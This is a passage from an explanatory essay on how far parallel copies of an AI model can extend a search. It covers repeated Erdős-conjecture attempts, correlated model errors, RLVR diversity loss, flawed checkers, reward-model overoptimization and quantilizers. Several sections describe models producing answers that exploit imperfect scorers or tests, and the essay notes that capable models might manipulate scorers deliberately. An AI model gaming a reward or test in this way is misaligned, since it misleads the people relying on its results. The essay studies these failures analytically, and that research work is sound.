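For #74 and #126, repetition added no new result, since every attempt succeeded, but it could have saved time. The six runs on #74 took between 5 and 19 hours, averaging about 11. Starting all six at once and stopping when the first finished would have produced the disproof in 5 hours, at a total cost of perhaps $280, compared with an average of $159 for one run.

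### More attempts, or longer ones?

The number of resolved conjectures rose from two to five with further attempts, but these also had larger budgets. Each of the three additional conjectures cost more than $300 to resolve, so one attempt at each might have been enough if it had been allowed to run longer.

The software underestimated spending during the test, which helps to separate the two explanations. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the true ones. Each failed attempt in the benchmark had therefore cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only the solutions that had cost at most $300 at the true prices.

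This changes the picture for #1. Astra disproved it in the benchmark run itself, for $405, and the correction then struck the result out. One attempt was enough, given more money. (Two of the four attempts at #1 did fail, so another benchmark run might have missed it.)

Conjecture #548 is the best evidence that repeated attempts help. The conjecture is that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern, or tree, of a given size. One attempt proved it at a cost of $363, after the benchmark attempt had spent at least $545 without finding a proof. The benchmark attempt therefore seems to have failed because of bad luck rather than too small a budget. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, which fits this explanation, since an attempt that happens on a short argument needs little further work to complete it.

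It is unclear whether conjecture #571 needed repeated attempts or just a longer one. Its one success cost $617, at least $45 more than the failed benchmark attempt had spent, so that attempt might have succeeded if it had run slightly longer. Bloom thinks this proof is the most difficult of the five, which also suggests that length mattered. But a third attempt failed too, and three attempts are too few to tell whether the problem is hard or the failures were unlucky, since one success in three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent.

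Two complications weaken even the case of #548. First, the extra attempts used different agent configurations, so the successful one may have had a better set-up. In earlier work on other conjectures, the standard agent's delegation framework and library of papers made no difference to accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, but the extra attempts may have varied other things. Second, the agent's budget display was wrong. When an attempt had spent $300, the display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the model paced its work accordingly, and nobody knows what it would have done with the correct figure.

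On a cautious count, single attempts costing up to about $570 resolved three conjectures, repeated attempts probably resolved a fourth, and the fifth needed a longer run, better luck or both.

Counting failed attempts, the two additional conjectures cost about $90,000 each, compared with about $12,000 each for the three from the benchmark run. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but at the true prices its 65 failures alone must have cost more than $35,000. Subtracting that leaves something like $180,000 for the attempts that yielded the two additional conjectures.

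All 172 attempts at 56 conjectures failed. This is the strongest evidence here for the bounded-search objection, at least for this model and these budgets, but it comes from an average of three attempts per conjecture, or about 1.6 selection bits. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence against a chance that high. At that rate, a hundred attempts at each conjecture would be expected to resolve about 35 of the 56, for some $5.6 million at $1,000 an attempt. If the chance were one in a million, the same money would almost certainly buy nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more" and call for a systematic study of how results grow with the number of attempts and with the budget for each. There is still very little such data for problems of this difficulty.

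### Seventeen by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by OpenAI. Astra had failed to resolve 63 of the conjectures, and it had tried 56 of those repeatedly, with 172 failures. Only seven of the 63 were outside that group, so at least five of the twelve newly solved conjectures must have come from it.

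The OpenAI results came from a newer, unreleased model, and a better model raises *p* itself, so they don't prove that a wider search eventually succeeds. If a conjecture has a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt with the old model and an even chance with the new one, the new model will probably settle it within a few attempts. To measure what repeated attempts contribute, one has to hold the model fixed and vary how many times it runs.

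OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper in its release came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If so, the release is evidence of how far one run can now reach rather than of what repeated attempts add, and it shows that the limit on a single agent can rise quickly. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating any claim of solving problems in one shot with a single agent as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also lists a Retraction Watch article of 8 October on OpenAI's withdrawal of some of the manuscripts.

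The release did involve a kind of wide search, but it was a search across many problems. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 722 manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A company that doesn't mind which problems it solves can try each one once, keep whatever works, and have many successes even when the chance on any particular problem is small. Those successes are little evidence of whether ten thousand attempts would solve a problem on which one attempt fails.

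### The failures that nobody publishes

Terence Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most public evidence about AI and mathematics has a severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". The number of attempts, the computing they used and the amount of human help often stay private too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator.

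OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents "a selection of ten results" and puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution. The announcement is compatible with a cost of about $200 per major result, if there were no such problems, or $20,000, if OpenAI also spent $200 on each of 990 problems it failed to solve.

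Epoch's published figures show how much more a whole test can cost than its successes alone. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five conjectures, cost $1,586 in total, while the whole test cost about 140 times as much.

Some other projects disclose their failures. George Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose work Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In 2026 its organisers ran four systems on ten problems, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven. One organiser told Scientific American that a set of models working together sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and produced a wrong answer. For its October release, OpenAI gave the number of problems it had posed and overall estimates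 of the computing involved. It omitted the prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing prompts and compute costs.

Unreported failures can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate how much further many copies can search than one. If a company reports one successful run and leaves out ten thousand failures, readers will credit a single agent with the result of a large joint search and think the result is easier to repeat than it is. If another company makes ten thousand attempts at a problem, finds nothing and doesn't report it, the public record lacks the kind of evidence that would show where extra copies stop helping.

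## Do copies of one model search different places?

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent. Copies of one model benefit less from repeated attempts than the formula predicts, because they share the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. If a model has misunderstood a tax rule, a thousand copies filling in returns that depend on it will mostly get them wrong.

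With the model and the prompt fixed, the copies are independent in the sense that the words one picks at random don't affect the words another picks. But nobody knows beforehand whether a task suits the model, and if it doesn't, it suits none of the copies. This is why many attempts at each problem can solve far fewer problems than the model's average success rate suggests.

### What makes copies differ

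Two copies that receive the same text calculate the same probabilities for the next word, so any difference between them must come from the random choice among words. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely word, and a million copies write more or less the same answer. Higher settings give more variety, but if the setting is too high, the text stops making sense.

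Copies seldom receive the same text, because users phrase their requests differently and developers write different instructions. Their tools may differ too, so that one copy can search the web while another has only a calculator. An agent that has spent three hours on a bug has a record of failed repairs in its context that no other copy has. These differences change how likely a copy is to try each approach, whereas repeated sampling from the same text draws from the same probabilities. That may be why web search increased the number of FrontierMath problems solved by more than further runs of GPT-5 did.

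If a solution has zero probability under every prompt the copies receive, adding more copies won't find it. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, but the sampling software often reduces it to zero. With top-p sampling at 0.9, a common setting, the software keeps only the most likely next words that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, and discards the rest. No copy with that prompt can then write a text that needs a discarded word at any point.

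### The cost of correlation

Suppose the quality of a candidate follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the candidates of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. The quality of copy *i* then splits into two parts:

*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = √*r* · *Z* + √(1 − *r*) · *E*<sub>*i*</sub>

*Z* is the same for all the copies on a given task, and might stand for how well the model understands it. *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the luck of one copy. Both are independent standard normal variables, so the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1, as it should be. Since every copy has the same *Z*, the selector's choice depends only on the luck. *Z* averages zero over many tasks, so the expected best of *n* copies is

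√(1 − *r*) × the expected best of *n* independent draws.

At *r* = 0.75 the factor is one half. The best of a billion independent draws is about 6.1 standard deviations above average, so the best of a billion such copies is about 3.05 above. The best of a thousand independent draws would be higher than that.

| Correlation between copies | Expected best of a billion copies, in standard deviations | Independent draws that would do as well |
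|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 1 billion |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | about 9 million |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | about 70,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.05 | about 500 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | about 23 |

These figures are averages over tasks, and the shared part makes results vary widely from task to task. At *r* = 0.75, the best of a billion copies reaches about 4.8 on a task where *Z* is two standard deviations above average, but only 1.3 where it is two below. One candidate from an unrelated source would beat 1.3 about one time in ten, so on a task of the second kind, a handful of different models could improve the best result more than another billion copies.

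The result depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Suppose that shared weights again halve the individual part of each score, but that this part has the heavy tail described earlier, where the best score grows with the square root of *n*. A billion copies are then worth 250 million independent draws, compared with only 500 under the bell curve. The formula also assumes that every pair of copies is equally correlated, although two copies with the same prompt are probably more alike than two with different prompts. It further assumes that the selector recognises the best candidate. Finally, *r* measures whether copies do equally well, not whether they give the same answer, so two copies can both fail to prove a theorem with attempts that have nothing in common.

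### Models from different companies

Mixing different models does not necessarily remove the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error by only 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for independent errors.

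The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models made unrelated forecasts near 50 per cent, both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would still be strongly correlated.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because a model can be wrong in several ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even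 after allowing for company and design, which suggests that models may become more alike as they improve. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because a good exam question has a wrong answer that tempts nearly everyone, so people would often pick the same one too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but all 20 firms missed any good ones among them.

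### Time is a river

Similarity is harder to judge when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, based on real users' requests, 50 times each. A program turned answers with similar content into similar lists of numbers, then scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum.

Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the best-known example, the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed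 to form two clusters, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these claims with 15 newer models and some of the original answers. They found no sign of two clusters. The plot that had shown two clusters reduced the data to two dimensions, and in the new data two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the full data all found more than two groups. A language model also labelled the new answers by the comparisons they made, allowing several per answer. It found that 80.5 per cent compared time to a river and 13.6 per cent to a weaver, with sculptors and pickpockets between them in frequency. In the original answers, the figures were 90.2 per cent for the river and 3.3 per cent for weaving. Time also drew some of the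 least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

This corrects the description but does little to refute the worry, since one idea in 80 or 90 per cent of the answers is more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. For a search, however, the rare answers matter most. Seven of the 750 new answers compared time to a book. At that rate, 500 more answers from the same mix of models would have a 99 per cent chance of including another. But much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer, so copies of a single model might never produce it.

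The objection about the baseline is more damaging. Answers to unrelated prompts differ in topic and vocabulary, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same prompt with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on the method. In one of the original experiments, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, which is still two to three times the share under the stricter comparison. The finding about eight models is also hard to interpret, because the count would have been about 22 if answers carried no trace of their model and one if the models were completely separated.

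Newer models are not obviously more varied. The average similarity among one model's answers was still 0.805. People have also likened time to a river since Heraclitus, but a comparison with their answers is still missing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether different instructions make the answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues had found that a sampling method meant to increase variety left most of the repetition, and had called for changes in training. (Their current version presents training as one part of a broader approach, and describes two "visually prominent regions" instead of clusters.) Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured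 diversity. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified to about 34 per cent. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers could not be classified. The new instructions clearly moved copies away from the most common idea, but may not have led them to new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they "do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real".

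### Six disproofs, three arguments

GPT-6 Astra resolved three of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős more than once, so mathematicians can check whether it used the same argument each time. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in what they call an "initial superficial examination". They found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74 and three among the four proofs of #126. The two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same.

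Two of the four proofs of #126, picked at random, have a one in six chance of sharing an argument. For #74 the chance is between 20 and 40 per cent, depending on how the six disproofs divide among the three arguments. So the copies searched different places, at least on these two conjectures, which Astra resolved on every attempt. There may be fewer ways to disprove the harder #1, but two disproofs are too few to tell. The attempts also differed in budget and set-up, so random sampling may not explain all the variety.

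### Does training narrow the search?

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises the success rate of a single attempt, but it may also lead copies of the model to try the same few approaches.

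Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already write. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did expand the range of problems it could solve.

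A likely cause is the small number of attempts during training. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training then has no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, successes on other problems keep strengthening the model's habits. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved.

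*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes that the training adds nothing. It argues that base models look better than they are because, over many attempts, they get some answers right by luck. When the reasoning also had to be right, training helped at every number of attempts. But luck can't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve, and found sound reasoning from the base model on 24 of 25 and from the trained model on 23 of 25.

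In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training made some problems solvable that a base model had failed 256 times, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. On the OlympiadBench test, the model's reach, meaning the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell from 78.5 to 68.7 per cent under one standard method. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts extended the model's reach on difficult tests beyond the base model's. A modified method that concentrates on such problems kept reach at or slightly above the base model's on three tests. On a fourth, AIME 2025, it raised reach from 53 to 63 per cent, a gain of three problems out of thirty.

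It is also uncertain whether the newly solvable problems were out of reach before. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time. Longer training may help more. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a project, ProRL, in which reach kept growing on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports that whether reach grows or shrinks depends on the subject. Much of the detailed evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest ones.

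Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, located the loss more exactly, using puzzles in which the model has to reach a target such as 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution to these puzzles. Between an early and a late stage of training, a small model's success per attempt rose from 5 to 29 per cent, but the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34 to 11 per cent, and the share of puzzles it solved within 256 attempts fell from 60 to 39 per cent. The late-stage model still solved more puzzles than the original model, which had solved only 23 per cent within 256 attempts because it rarely wrote its answers in a valid form.

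Most of the change was in the first step. The late model had almost stopped using certain first steps, but it could still complete solutions that began with them. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening of a route it rarely took, such as "4 ×", its success by that route rose from 1.8 to 21 per cent. The early model reached only 11 per cent with the same help. Asking for a different method in the prompt did not restore the variety. If larger models behave in the same way, a million users who only word their requests differently may get much the same search, while a few who supply an unusual first step could lead the model to solutions that its copies would otherwise almost never reach.

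## What does a wider search find when the scorer is flawed?

More copies give a selector more right answers to find, but also more wrong ones to mistake for them.

### The ceiling on accepted answers

The simplest selector accepts or rejects each answer, and people use the first answer it accepts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. In one attempt, a right answer passes with probability *pt*, and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

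*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts, *n*, doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but not the chance that what passes is right.

Suppose 10 per cent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right 69 per cent of the time. Someone who makes up to ten attempts, stopping at the first accepted answer, gets a right answer 55 per cent of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 69 per cent.

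The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 20 here, or 4.3 bits. Selecting among a million copies can provide up to 20 bits, but this checker can contribute only 4.3 bits towards the right answer. If one attempt in a million is right, the checker accepts about 50,000 wrong answers for each right one. For most accepted answers to be right, it would have to accept fewer than one in a million wrong answers. A proof checker like the one used for the Erdős conjectures comes close to *f* = 0.

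Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much a flawed checker matters when models write programs. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval and 50 for each task in MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The tests supplied with the tasks acted as the checker, and a much larger set then showed which accepted programs worked. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the supplied tests contained only whole numbers.

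Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the supplied tests but failed the larger set. As a result, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. The results are from 2024 and the models are now out of date, but there is still a limit to how much more attempts can improve any model's accuracy when its checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

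Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow if a faulty program does four times as much harm as a working one does good. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. The limit is low even though each attempt is as good as the last, because a task that has already produced several rejected programs is probably a hard one, and on hard tasks more of the accepted programs are wrong.

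Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how quickly this happens. In a simplified version of HumanEval, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87 per cent of the time. It solves the hard ones 13 per cent of the time, and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong programs. Programs accepted on the first attempt are then right 84 per cent of the time. For the second attempt the figure is 58 per cent, and for the third it is 42 per cent, so from then on a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. (With some other models, such as Code Llama, accepted programs got worse much more slowly.)

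### Paying for better checks

Computing power can also be used to improve the checker, which raises the ceiling. If a second check also passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only one wrong answer in 400 passes both, and the ceiling in the example rises from 69 to 98 per cent. Running the same software tests twice doesn't help, because they give the same result. A language model's verdict on an answer varies from run to run, so asking it several times can help.

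In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and then judge each answer several times. They selected the answer with the best average verdict, and when several were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs.

| Test | Questions | Right with one attempt | Right with the most common of 200 answers | Right with the best-judged of 200 answers |
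|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers were 1, and only one was the correct answer, 601. The correct solution got an average score of 98 per cent, while solutions ending in 1 averaged 36 per cent. A vote would have chosen 1. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the vote and the reward model missed nearly all such rare correct answers.

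On questions where at least one answer was right, the judge picked a right one more often as the pool grew. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify.

They ran each test only once, and 15 questions are too few for a precise measurement. They also found that models are very poor at checking answers unless the instructions help, for instance by telling them to compare candidates or rewrite a solution as a formal proof. Averaging verdicts removes errors that vary between runs but leaves the misunderstandings that all copies share. On the AIME problem above, the second-highest verdict, 76 per cent, went to a wrong answer that 11 runs had given.

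Checking each step as it is written made the clicking lock easy to open, but it also lets small errors in the checker add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text made of the letters a, b and c that is valid as long as it contains no c. Suppose the checker scores a text ending in "a" 10 per cent too high. A program that follows the scores letter by letter then picks "a" 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. In a text of 10,000 letters, that adds about 238 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number, so the finished text is quite unlike a typical valid one. The paper proves that, for many kinds of error, letting the program erase letters at random intervals, guided by the same checker, stops the bias from growing with length.

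### Why quality peaks and then falls

Most requests come with no tests, and their answers can't be proved right or wrong. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to rank candidates. Each extra candidate may rank above the current top one, so the number of copies continues to matter.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this does to true quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and best-of-*n* then chose answers by the smaller models' scores. When the large model rated the winners, their gain over an average answer followed the curve

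gain = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The gain is greatest at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance it falls back to zero, so the answer picked as the best of *n* is no better than a random one. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, for illustration. Its last two rows assume far more draws than the experiment used.

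| Draws | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| A million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| A billion | 4.4 | 0.50 |

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean comes from true quality. The top-scoring answer out of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true quality of about 3.4, which is still better than the top-scoring answer out of a thousand.

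Quality falls only if the scorer's errors grow as scores rise. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, so a reward model learns to score them higher. This is useful when choosing among ten candidates, but among a million, some are far longer than anything in the training data, and they get the highest scores even though the extra length no longer improves them. This is the same process as edge instantiation, though each copy has written only one answer.

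This happened less with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. That result counts against the bounded-search objection, because in this experiment the point at which selection became harmful depended on the scorer and the number of candidates, and very little on how capable each copy was.

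The experiment may understate the problem because it measures only the gap between the small reward models and the large one, which itself differs from what people want. It also used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much selection a scorer can support

The peak moves outwards as the scorer learns from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far. In their model, answers vary in quality along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scorer learns from *M* comparisons between pairs. With a divergence of *K* from the original model, the average gain can't exceed

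σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*sM*)}),

where *s* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The scorer can do no better than choose the best suitable answer among those compared. Since best-of-*n* has a divergence of about log *n* − 1, the number of draws that can still help grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. To make full use of a thousand times as many copies, a company might need a thousand times as many human judgements.

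Real scorers also generalise to answers they have never seen, which this model covers only crudely through *s*. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. Each trained model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true quality each reached rose roughly with the square root of log *M*. If the gain were strictly proportional to this square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well.

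### When the largest errors win

Rare, very large scoring errors also affect how badly a search can go wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and error. They keep only answers that score above a threshold and examine how the true quality of those answers changes as the threshold rises.

If the scorer's error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the top-scoring answers rises without limit as the search widens. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of an unselected answer. This second result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

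Suppose the scorer's errors follow the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, while true quality follows a bell curve. Among a million answers, the largest error is about 1,800 and the highest true quality is 4.9, so the answer with the largest error almost always gets the highest score. Because the errors are unrelated to quality, that answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

A heavy tail in the scores is a reason to keep adding copies only if it comes from real differences in quality. A developer who sees one answer score 1,800 can't tell from the score whether the answer is unusually good or the scorer is wrong, and has to inspect the answer.

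A limit on the KL divergence doesn't solve this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence by giving answers with enormous scores slightly more often. Capping the score prevents this but can distort the task. If a trading agent's recorded profits and losses are capped at a fixed amount, the agent has no more reason to avoid a loss ten times that amount than a loss at the cap.

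The evidence on existing reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score very highly, and found only small gains. However, they could check only a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible texts.

Under their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should never make quality fall. Quality did fall in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, probably because the errors depended on quality. Suppose a scorer rates excellent and terrible answers perfectly and makes light-tailed errors only on mediocre ones. If those errors are typically twice as large as the real differences in quality, nearly all of the very highest scores go to overrated mediocre answers, whose average quality is no better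 than that of a random draw.

Selection is useless in that example, but it is harmful when whatever raises the score also makes the answer worse, as with the extra stops that made the flight to Lima cheaper.

### A cautious agent and an outside selector

Some safety proposals limit how hard each agent optimises. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a useful test case because its limit comes with a guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead start from ordinary trades, such as those human traders make, rank them by expected profit, and pick one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 1 per cent if *q* = 0.01).

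Let *g*(*a*) be the ordinary probability of an action *a*, and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The average harm of ordinary behaviour, *H*, is the sum of *g*(*a*)*h*(*a*) over all actions. Suppose someone runs *n* quantilizers and keeps the chosen action they like best.

1. Picking from the top fraction *q* makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely, so one pick is *a* with probability at most *g*(*a*)/*q*, and its expected harm is at most *H*/*q*.
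2. Action *a* can win only if at least one of the *n* picks is *a*, which has probability at most *n* × *g*(*a*)/*q*.
3. Multiplying by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions, the winner's expected harm is at most *nH*/*q*.

The guarantee therefore loosens from 1/*q* to *n*/*q*. If one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash, a single quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. For the best of a thousand picks, the limit is one in ten. For the best of 10,000, it is 100 per cent, so there is no longer any guarantee.

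These limits describe a plausible worst case. If the trades that cause crashes are also the most profitable, and the selector keeps the most profitable pick, the actual chance of a crash is 9.5 per cent with a thousand picks and 63 per cent with 10,000. A selector that chose at random would preserve the original guarantee, and one that screened out dangerous trades could improve on it.

Making each agent more cautious doesn't restore the guarantee. Even with *q* = 1, when the agents copy ordinary behaviour and do no optimising, the most profitable of a thousand trades can be up to a thousand times as likely to cause a crash as an ordinary one.

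If all thousand picks went ahead, the expected total harm would still be at most *nH*/*q*, spread over a thousand trades. Selection can concentrate that risk in the one trade that takes place.

### When modest agents produce an extreme result

A checker that returns the first answer to pass works much like a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of attempts that pass. In the first example, 14.5 per cent of attempts pass, so no answer can become more than about seven times as likely as it was in a single attempt, however many copies run. Unlike a ranking, a pass-or-fail test therefore protects against extreme results.

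This protection is weak on hard tasks, where few attempts pass. If one attempt in a million solves a problem and three in a million pass the test without solving it, three in four accepted answers are wrong. The protection also disappears if someone ranks the answers that pass, for example by choosing the fastest program that passes the tests.

In another version of the Lima example, each booking agent picks one itinerary at random, without comparing fares. One itinerary in 10,000 has the lowest fare but requires two nights in airports. If a program buys the cheapest of ten picks, the traveller gets that itinerary about once in a thousand trips. If it buys the cheapest of 100,000 picks, she almost certainly gets it, which is edge instantiation even though each agent considered only one option.

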